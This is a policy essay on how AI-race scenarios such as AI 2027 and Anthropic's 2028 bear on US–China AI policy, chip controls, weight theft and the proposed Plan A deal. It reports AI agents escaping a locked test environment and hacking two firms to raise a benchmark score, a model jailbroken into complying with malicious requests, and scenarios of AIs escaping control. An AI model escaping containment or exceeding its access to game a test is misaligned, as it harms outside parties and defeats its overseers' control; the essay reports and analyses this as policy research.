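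The possibility of an intelligence explosion weakens both arguments. If AI could rapidly improve itself, a two per cent lead might become enormous before anyone caught up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because they expect progress to run into limits on chips, factories and electricity. They add that even if they are wrong, racing to build a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control would be reckless. *AI 2027* accepts the explosion but reaches the same conclusion about racing. Abiri cites it in a footnote to illustrate how stolen weights can wipe out a safety margin and how a race leaves less time for diplomacy.

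The theft scenarios are hard to use as an argument for fewer rules. In *AI 2027*, weak company security and late government demands make the theft possible. Aschenbrenner wanted the government closely involved in the labs. A reader who took either text seriously might support more regulation of American companies, at least on security.

But readers can take the US–China rivalry from these stories and ignore the warnings about AI itself. Arbel and Tokson quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to integrate AI quickly and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In *AI 2027*, imperfect alignment leads to the destruction of humanity. Hegseth's conclusion is the one the scenario's writers most wanted to prevent, though there is no sign that he took it from a scenario.

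It is harder to say how much deregulation race talk has caused. Abiri himself thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If so, they wanted fewer rules anyway and would have found another argument without China. But Samm Sacks told Transformer that people in Washington can get almost anything approved by linking it to China, which suggests the argument persuades people who would otherwise object. It doesn't always work. The advertisements for the ban on state AI rules warned about China, but Congress did not enact the ban.

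### Moves towards restraint

In 2026 the United States put some restraints on its own companies and held some talks with China. If race stories pushed policy steadily in one direction, it should have become less willing to do either. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it because officials had found similar capabilities.

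On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

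A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories were worried about competitive pressure as AI began to automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted a way to coordinate in future and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

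The letter matters here because many of the people building these systems said they wanted the option of slowing down. They also wanted an international arrangement, which would address Vance's question about whether China would pause. They had less need than most people of a scenario like *AI 2027* to persuade them. Its plot turns on automated research and competitive pressure, but the signatories could watch both at work and had just seen a serious accident.

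IFP, a think tank that promotes innovation, examined the letter's claims in an August report. It found some evidence that companies were close to automating AI research but thought the resulting dangers were less well understood. It proposed setting thresholds for automated research in advance. The government would encourage any company that crossed one to move computing power and staff to safety work or to new uses for existing models. The report's 23 recommendations also show that American policy can combine rivalry with restraint. IFP wanted tighter chip controls, action against distillation and a longer American lead, but it also wanted the government to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. More than two years after Aschenbrenner had made security his most urgent demand, IFP was still asking federal agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights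 from theft, so Washington had evidently been quicker to adopt the language of a race than to take precautions against theft.

The talks moved quickly that autumn, but the signals from Washington were mixed. In mid-September Trump called the recent concern about AI risks a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). Two days later, Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) reported that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was open to discussing shared risks with China. Earlier in the year Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

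Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in late September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that they had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Because they apply the new term to AI in general, its similarity to the language of *AI 2027* doesn't show that the two governments expect what that scenario predicts.

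Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. They had also agreed on a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

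Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Michelle Ng reported that the two leaders had not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced one substantive agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

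These measures would help in an emergency, but they would not slow development in either country. They also build on Biden and Xi's agreement to open a channel on AI, made in November 2023, before either theft scenario appeared. The talks are hard to reconcile with the critics' strongest claim, that race stories have pushed cooperation out of consideration. But the critics could still be right that with less talk of a race, the two governments might have started sooner or agreed on more, and Trump gave the race as his reason for refusing new guardrails.

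### How much can we attribute to the stories?

Of the two, *Situational Awareness* is more likely to have made policy more hawkish. It openly told the United States to win, and it circulated among people close to Trump before the 2024 election. If it affected policy, the most likely example is the commission's proposal, which followed within months. But the evidence for a link is circumstantial, and the commission only advises Congress.

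*AI 2027* came out after Washington had already made most of its shift toward a more hawkish policy. Its best-documented effect on a senior official was on Vance, who had read it and was willing to discuss a pause but wasn't sure what to think. Stories have the most influence on people who are nearly undecided, so the uncertainty he expressed in Rome is some reason to take the critics' worry seriously. He later opposed slowing AI. By then he had spent more than a year in an administration committed to American dominance, and AI companies were pressing him for rules he distrusted. The scenario, which he had read the previous spring, was probably a small part of why he took that position.

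The stories may also have influenced policy less directly, by giving officials a vivid example for arguments they were already making. That kind of influence is hard to document. The best evidence would be a memo, or testimony from an official who changed position after reading one of the stories. Even then, the effect would have to be large to matter compared with seven years of corporate lobbying, the export controls and the shock of DeepSeek, all of which would have happened without either story.

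## Does guarding American AI against China help or hinder cooperation?

Whether guarding American AI helps or hinders cooperation depends on how the United States does it. Preventing the theft of models deprives China of nothing it is entitled to, and Chinese companies want to protect their own models in the same way. Cutting off China's supply of chips does hurt China, and may make some agreements impossible. People who favour chip controls reply that they could still help cooperation, because a country with a secure lead has time to be careful and something to bargain with. If so, a scenario about model theft that made Washington more hawkish might also make the world safer.

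### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026 while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, makes this case at length. It argues that Chinese labs have excellent researchers but too few chips, and have stayed close behind American labs partly by distilling American models and partly by evading export controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American rules didn't prevent this because they covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

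In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, Washington has cracked down on both practices. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so when an American lab makes a breakthrough, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers get into more American infrastructure, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI to much of the world.

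The culprits in both scenarios are companies that copy a model's answers or get hold of chips, and nobody steals any weights. The danger is a powerful Chinese state, whereas in *AI 2027* it is mainly the AI itself. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line.

Anthropic says that a neck-and-neck contest would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports talks with China on safety, but says they have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead.

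Anthropic argues that Chinese labs are less careful, and reports that only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of last year. A US government testing body found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a serious difference, but it doesn't show that close competition causes carelessness, because the American labs were in the same competition and did much better. Companies may take less care when they are behind. In that case, a bigger American lead could make Chinese labs less careful, as happens to DeepCent in *AI 2027*.

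### Would the leader slow down?

A lead gives a country time to be careful, but the country also has to want to use it. Aschenbrenner imagined spending six months of a long lead on safety. In Anthropic's better scenario the lead simply keeps growing, and nobody pauses. (The company may be more open to the idea than the scenario suggests. In June the Future of Life Institute, where Brakel works, put out a statement on Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI, which said that the company was considering a pause.)

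Beating China would also leave the American companies competing with one another. Anthropic expects a small number of labs to lead in 2028, all of them American. Each would still fear losing customers and researchers to the others, so a 24-month lead over China might not give any of them time to spare. The government would have to restrain the companies or let them agree to slow down to turn the national lead into time for safety, and Anthropic's three requests to policymakers include neither measure.

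An article in Lawfare argues, contrary to Anthropic, that cooperation makes more sense when the contest is close. When two countries are level, either might lose, so both have reason to prefer a truce, while a country that is well ahead has less to gain from one. The American President in *AI 2027* reasons this way, and so did Trump when he cited the American lead as his reason for avoiding new guardrails. A large lead may well make China more willing to talk, as Anthropic expects, but it could also make the United States less willing to offer anything.

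Leverage is also useful only to a government that is willing to trade. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that American negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks, although Beijing had wanted to discuss them more consistently than anything else. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that was right. He says the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for chips, because a government that doesn't care about a safety problem will not solve it as a favour. This is persuasive for research and testing, which require sustained effort, but less so for a limit on computing power, which a reluctant government could still comply with if inspectors were able to check. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* is more hopeful about bargaining,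 and suggests that Trump's taste for deals might create openings with Beijing.

The leverage may also be shrinking. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, Beijing still has reason to want better chips, but China has evidently begun planning to do without them.

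Winning the race would not remove the need for an agreement either, according to *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, by a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. If China later built an AI with even a small chance of disrupting American nuclear command, the United States would be in danger however good its own AI was. It would need China to stop, and a way to confirm that China had stopped. Persuading China to yield might take a truly dominant lead, which is far from assured. But the methods for checking, which researchers have barely studied, would be just as useful to two governments that wanted to avoid a race in the first place.

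### Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered Anthropic about two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He disputes seven of the company's assumptions, beginning with the deadline. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but the company's date was now 2028. Ding says that people in AI governance have been telling him since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

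Ding argues mainly that powerful technologies spread slowly. Anthropic says an army could put a new AI capability into the field in weeks, but Ding has studied more than ten technologies with many uses, including electricity, and found that they took much longer to change economies and armed forces. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and its main effects were on communications, transport and logistics, not spectacular new weapons. Ding also doesn't think China would be unusually quick to adopt AI. It has big cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate.

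If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of one or two years matters less and the drawbacks of chip controls become more serious. China would have time to build its own advanced chips and rearrange its supply chains so that future controls no longer work.

Ding's history is a weaker guide to AI that improves itself, a possibility that one reader complained he hardly considered. He does mention it, and responds with an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and Ding expects a whole economy or army to find the adjustment far harder. But the thieves in *AI 2027* use Agent-2 for AI research, so they only need to reorganise a laboratory. Software can also change quickly. Anthropic reports that after Firefox's developers got access to its Mythos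 model, they fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

Ding also calls Anthropic's two futures a false choice. He points out that American and Chinese AI are already entangled. For example, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from Moonshot. He doubts that Chinese success in AI would spread dictatorship around the world, noting that the internet failed to spread democracy. Anthropic also leaves out the future Plan A proposes, in which the two governments reach an agreement while they are still close in AI.

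Ding is less convincing when he doubts that a large lead would be safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues, but the passage is about adding teams to a race. In their model, a leader that can see its rivals takes more care as its lead grows, which supports Anthropic's position. Competition among American companies would be a better basis for Ding's doubts, because a lead over China does not reduce it.

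In a footnote he adds that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if governments come to rely on devices in the chips to verify an agreement. He doesn't explain how, but such devices work only if both countries trust the hardware. If China is cut off from American chips, it will use its own, which American inspectors would know less about. It would also have good reason to suspect that any American device was another form of control. Ding accepts that the controls might still be worth the harm to cooperation, but objects that Anthropic does not acknowledge that harm.

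### The American interest in cooperating

Brakel's *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) argues against Aschenbrenner, but its warnings about losing control of AI and about pre-emptive attacks apply to Anthropic too. Americans can accept both warnings without trusting China or putting humanity's interests before their own.

The risk of an attack challenges the idea that a bigger lead is safer. Anthropic describes an overwhelming American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression. That may be true once the advantage exists, but the dangerous time would be earlier, when rivals could see the advantage coming and still had a chance to prevent it. Brakel predicts that they would probably attack, but no government has faced that situation. Washington has been tightening its chip controls since 2022 without provoking a war, though perhaps only because nobody has yet come close to a decisive lead.

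Brakel accepted that cooperating would be foolish if China were going to race regardless. But he thought more cautious people were winning the argument in Beijing, and pointed out that Xi had raised the risks of AI at a Party meeting in July 2024. He hoped the West would strengthen the cautious side at the upcoming meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and at the Paris summit. He saw the institutes as neutral ground where technical experts could work on keeping AI under human control. At the Paris summit, however, Vance warned against excessive regulation.

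Talking to China can also serve a narrower American interest. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that safety talks would show Washington what progress China was making and where it was vulnerable. This argument might persuade an American hawk, but it would also give a Chinese official who heard it a reason to say less in the meetings.

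### Protecting models and denying chips

The objection that guarding AI provokes China is much stronger against chip controls than against security measures. Vetting staff, isolating data centres and encrypting weights protect a model from thieves, whereas chip controls deny China something it could otherwise buy or rent, whether or not any Chinese company has stolen anything. If the roles were reversed, American officials would have little reason to complain about Chinese labs locking up their weights. But when China restricted exports of rare earths, which many industries need, American officials spent months trying to get supplies restored.

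China already has an interest in protecting models. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Ding, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found agreement on the need to protect model weights from theft. A Chinese industry report raised the danger in 2021, Tencent described ways of protecting weights, and a Chinese standards body told AI companies to keep the systems that train models separate from those that serve customers. The paper found little common ground on restricting inputs such as data and computing power.

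The two governments are also starting to guard their models in similar ways. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. Its leaders fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks, much as American officials fear Chinese use of American models. If China closes its best models, American testers will have a harder time finding out how safe they are, because outsiders can more easily test a model that anyone can download.

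Better security can still worry a rival, because a lead that nobody can steal makes racing more tempting, as in the worked example. But an agreement to limit AI could collapse if a spy or a criminal gang stole a powerful model, so both governments would need good security for the agreement to last. One participant in the discussion of *Contain and verify* suggested that poor security might help instead, because governments that already had many of each other's spies inside them would have fewer secrets to lose to inspectors. However, each government would learn from leaks only what its spies happened to find, and leaks would also give more people access to the models.

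There is a stronger case that chip controls slow China down, but they also do more damage to relations. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American effort to hold back Chinese AI risks a conflict and undoes progress towards global safety rules. So far the damage to diplomacy has been limited. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Three days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi still reached their agreement on military AI. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new rules would test the détente. Chip controls can therefore coexist with a modest agreement, but an agreement to limit AI development would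 require much more of both countries.

### Which measures does a theft story support?

A story about stolen weights is mainly an argument for better security. Chip controls would not have stopped the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, but they do reduce the damage, because DeepCent has too few chips to get as much out of its AIs as OpenBrain does. Someone who doubts that any company can keep out Chinese intelligence could therefore reasonably want chip controls in case security fails.

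Anthropic's account of theft leads it to ask policymakers to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, punish and prevent distillation, and promote exports of American AI. It doesn't ask for better protection of weights inside laboratories, because that would do little against a customer with a false account or a company renting chips in Malaysia. Measures against distillation fall between protection and denial, because they stop people from copying a model's abilities partly by denying Chinese users a product that others can buy.

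Politicians can easily blur these distinctions by calling all of it stealing. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) is testimony to an April 2026 House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". An "edge" could mean weights, ideas, chips or just being ahead. Once people think of the lead itself as something China might steal, almost any restriction on China looks like a defence against theft. Taken literally, *AI 2027* supports starting with guidelines for protecting weights. In practice, American policy has leaned towards denial, with several rounds of chip controls since 2022, while those guidelines lagged behind.

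### What rivals can still discuss

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union pointed missiles at each other but worked together to prevent accidental nuclear explosions, since neither gained from an accident in the other's arsenal. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for similar common interests in AI. They found the strongest agreement on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, consulting people outside government and using AI to improve safety. They found partial agreement on testing models, including for dangerous abilities such as helping to make chemical weapons. But American documents discussed AI escaping human control, the main danger in *AI 2027*, much more than Chinese ones did.

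These results call for some caution because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. They also warn that the subjects on which two countries agree are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing. Countries can probably agree more easily about reliable products because so little is at stake.

For the governments' own talks, they recommend starting with tests for abilities that threaten national security, and with keeping advanced AI away from criminals and terrorists. Weight theft is a suitable topic for these talks, since neither government wants a hacking group to get hold of a powerful model. Before the May summit, Hass and Chan noted in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that the US Treasury had also named threats from non-state actors as an area for cooperation. The AI safety channel that Trump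 and Xi agreed to set up in September fits this approach, since, according to Stanciuc, Washington had proposed it for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned a dialogue on AI for November.

Even talks about safety can reveal how to build dangerous models. From a good test of whether a model can design a dangerous virus, for example, the other country may learn how to build one that can. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests judging each topic by whether cooperating on it would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other country an opportunity to do harm. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should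 probably want its adversaries to have it too. Where the details are too sensitive to share, officials can discuss their general approach to testing.

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and they would share what they learned. He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. But officials who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none. A serious conversation can show whether the other side understands a danger, even if it can't prove that they will act. In the worked example, this could raise *p*, the probability that each government assigns to the other's restraint, without either having to take the other's word.

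Besides rivalry, cooperation faces bureaucratic obstacles. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders can approve a dialogue and still get little from it if no agency can test models, define danger thresholds and follow up on what the two countries agree. The American side has a particular problem because many of its senior officials leave whenever the presidency changes hands.

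None of these topics requires either country to stop building more powerful AI or to give up its chips. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to go further and use their September talks to explore slowing down. They would then have to discuss how many chips each country has and how it is using them, which is the information a government worried about theft would least like to share.

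## Does the authors' later plan for a US–China deal answer the critics?

Plan A makes it hard to believe that the *AI 2027* team wants the United States to race. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they take rivalry with China for granted, and Kokotajlo has since accepted a version of that complaint.

The plan, called Plan A, appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story by Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues, published on 9 July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The authors call Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to adopt it, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did. They endorsed neither ending of their 2025 story, but now say they want to advocate something good, instead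 of a lesser evil that could still lead to extinction or a global dictatorship.

### How the deal works

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo described the new president's options in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in late July, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The president could let the companies race (Plan D), use a few months of the American lead for safety work (Plan C), do that and sabotage Chinese AI (Plan B), or seek a complete shutdown (Plan S). The authors also wrote short stories about these plans. In those about B, C and D, talks with China fail because Washington won't let Beijing check whether the United States is keeping its promises.

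Under Plan A, each government declares where its AI chips are and lets the other inspect them. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how inspectors could find the chips. New chips are easy to track because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The Plan A team estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of all chips. The two countries then move these chips to inspected data centres, where monitoring devices show each government what the other's companies are doing.

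For about six months in 2029, nobody trains new models. Engineers use the time to refit existing data centres so they can serve customers but not train AI, and to build more secure ones for research. Kokotajlo says the governments could start without the monitoring devices by switching the chips off and sending people to check that they are cold, though paying customers would lose their service. He estimates that developing and making the first devices would cost under $10 billion.

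Training then resumes under a limit on AI capabilities, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs for alignment research. If alignment were still unsolved by 2040, the pause could continue. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and the authors still expect the economy to double roughly every year and only 8% of Americans to have jobs by 2036–37.

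Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips would eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous AI. One of the governments might also be hiding the missing 1.5% of its chips.

The team studied that last danger by imagining a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station. According to Alexander, they calculated that a project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. The inspected projects would have about 66 times as many chips. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks the secret project could succeed in two years should expect the big companies to need only a few months without a deal. By that reasoning, people who worry about cheating should also worry about the race.

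If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips might stop working unless the rival government kept sending them a code. Or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, while China built its own in Canada. Each could then seize the other's data centres without firing missiles at the other's home territory. Kokotajlo isn't committed to those two countries, and he admits the confrontation would be very frightening. He argues it would be less likely to start a world war than an attack on data centres outside Washington.

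### What would be left to steal?

Under Plan A, companies would publish nearly all their research, including algorithmic secrets, so spies would have little reason to steal it. The companies would still keep their model weights secure. The authors' supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, calls for security strong enough to resist a hostile state, because stolen weights would speed up secret projects and could help criminals.

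The supplement limits the information leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second, and a public database keeps a copy of everything that leaves. At that speed, a file of 10 terabytes would take about 116 days to get out, even if the thief had the whole connection. The theft in *AI 2027* took less than two hours. (Alexander says it would take decades under Plan A, which would be true only if the file were far larger or the thief could use just a small part of the connection.)

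The authors estimate that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders if companies published their research. The rest would be mostly improvements to training data, much of which would stay private. If the research were kept inside guarded buildings, 47% would still leak, because researchers go home and remember what they have seen. Reducing the leak to 14% would require researchers and inspectors to stay on site and have no communication with anyone outside. The authors call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts. But if the figures are even roughly right, a government would need extreme measures to keep the secrets Aschenbrenner wanted to protect.

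Kokotajlo doubts that American companies have many secrets left from China. He told 80,000 Hours he would assume that Chinese intelligence has "deeply penetrated" all of them. In an earlier interview with the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, he said security experts at the big labs had told him much the same. This is second-hand testimony from unnamed people, so it is weak evidence of any particular theft. Unusually, he concludes that the best way to slow down Chinese AI is to slow down American AI, because Chinese labs get many of their ideas from American ones through spying, imitation and distillation. Anthropic also believes that Chinese labs depend heavily on copying, but concludes that the United States should extend its lead.

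Publishing research would also make racing less rewarding, because rivals would be certain to copy the results. In the worked example, certain copying halves the trust a government needs before restraint becomes the better choice. The example doesn't fit exactly, because the United States would keep its lead in computing power. But the supplement makes a similar argument about companies. Many researchers think it is safer for AI to reason in words that people can read, yet each company has reason to look for a more powerful alternative in case its competitors find one. If everyone could see and copy the results, no company would gain much from looking.

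American hawks would find Plan A hard to accept because it deliberately gives away much of the US lead in algorithms, which Aschenbrenner considered the main American advantage. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession and part of the reason China might sign. In return, the deal would lock in some of the American advantage in computing power.

### Long odds

The authors don't think their plan, Plan A, is likely to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give it a 3–15% chance. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply about a 2–8% chance of a deal that happens and lasts a decade without serious impairment. 80,000 Hours reports a somewhat higher range, 5–20%, for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo has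 changed his estimate since publication and explained why on a Lawfare podcast, and Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) notes that the authors were still revising their material in late September. Even if governments adopted Plan A, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Friedman gives the authors credit for admitting the odds, but says a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy requires. Alexander acknowledges this assumption, saying that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they normally would, including by trying to thwart the United States. The story therefore tests whether a deal could survive hidden chips and mutual suspicion, but not whether an American president would propose one.

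Kokotajlo replies that governments can change their minds very quickly, pointing out that the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to using export controls to stop the release of a Claude model. His group has now run about 100 tabletop exercises. In quite a few, though not most, the American and Chinese players agreed to shut down advanced AI, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped. About ten exercises began with the two governments already interested in Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of these exercises, governments limited computing power without opening up the research and made little progress on alignment, and then a new administration sped up AI development again.

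The exercises are better evidence of what informed people can imagine than of what presidents will do. Fear of catastrophe did put AI at the top of the agenda when Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders agreed on a safety channel but not on a slowdown.

The deal could also easily come too late by Kokotajlo's own forecast. He thinks there is an even chance that AI will have taken over AI research by the end of 2028, and the deal in the story comes in 2029.

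### Who would settle an argument?

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. If Chinese regulators approved a training method that American regulators thought was dangerous, Washington would know, because the research is public, but it could only complain, bargain or threaten. Kokotajlo largely accepts this. He expects a lot of yelling at first, and hopes the governments will gradually develop a more formal process in which experts make the decisions. His model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two countries' staffs planned together constantly even as Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project.

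The policy researcher Séb Krier has nearly the opposite worry, that a small elite would ration the world's computing power and decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the deal creates no global planner. American and Chinese regulators would agree to ban only the most dangerous research, and anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban. It is difficult to satisfy both critics, because a serious dispute that nobody could settle might end the deal, but an authority strong enough to settle disputes would look much like the one Krier fears.

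In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the world could end up worse off if the deal broke down. He imagines people who stop a fire at the gates of their city, then build huge structures out of dry wood to help them study it. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than before. In the same way, Plan A holds back AI software while the world goes on building chips. Kokotajlo acknowledges the danger. A country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. To address this, the plan includes mutually assured compute destruction, as Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But destroying the new chips would not erase four years of published research, so a second race would still start with better algorithms. Kokotajlo replies that people would also know more about how to keep AI safe.

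Publishing research may be the least realistic part of the plan. Ajeya Cotra, who works on ways of monitoring AI companies at the evaluation group METR, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. She expects a more limited system in which outside auditors check the companies. The plan's authors also predict that the leading companies and much of the US government would object. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough, but he didn't trust the auditors. They say Plan A could work even if the research stayed secret, so giving up publication would weaken the plan but not defeat it.

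Other readers thought openness was dangerous in itself. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that somebody would publish a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances. Another pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would then both know the method, and either could use it in secret. More secrecy might keep dangerous ideas from criminals, but it would make the deal easier for the two governments to break.

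Verification could improve as AI does. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the agreement will become more stable once reliable lie detectors can show whether officials are cheating. But the detectors will be weak at the start, when the two governments trust each other least.

### Kokotajlo's second thoughts

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that domestic concerns might shape AI policy more than competition with China does. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he basically agreed and that the plan was "too DC-brained". The plan assumed that America can't regulate AI until China does the same, and that neither country trusts the other. As Kokotajlo summarized Ngo's point, this framing "concedes too much", since many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do.

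He now proposes that the United States act first. AI companies use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training. He suggests limiting that share to 20%, with the rest going to customers, and guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. Washington would then invite China to do something similar. China might catch up a little in the meantime, but he thinks Beijing would take an American proposal more seriously if American companies were already making some of the sacrifice.

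This is a substantial concession to the critics. Kokotajlo was arguing for cooperation, yet by his own account he gave too much weight to the rivalry. The same habit could have affected *AI 2027*, although he didn't say so. He said that events were going roughly as he had expected, except that AI had misbehaved more seriously than the scenario predicted for 2026 and the Trump administration had been more willing to stand up to AI companies. He did not discuss the forecast that China would start nationalising its AI research in mid-2026, which has proved less accurate.

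His description of China has also become less dramatic. He thinks its leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. They might want a deal if they understood the risk, or if they realised that superintelligence was close and that its advantage in chips would keep the United States ahead. Asked which country was less likely to want a deal, he said probably the United States, because leaders who are ahead tend to think things are going well.

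He also thinks export controls have probably made cooperation harder, mainly because of smuggling. If Beijing doesn't know where all the smuggled chips in China are, it can't prove to Washington that none are in a secret project, even if it wants to comply. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

### What Plan A can't undo

The critics made three claims about the theft scenarios, and Plan A deals best with the one about cooperation. Most of the plan is about how the two countries could work together while each expects the other to cheat. Anyone who now says the authors want a race has to explain why they spent a year designing an alternative.

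Plan A is a weaker reply to the claim that its authors presume rivalry. The designers of an inspection system can sensibly assume mutual distrust, and the plan's inspection rules are the same for both countries. But the detailed story about cheating has a Chinese culprit, while the authors write America as acting wisely. A companion story about a secret American project would have been fairer, and the team had material for one, because American players sometimes ran secret projects in the tabletop exercises.

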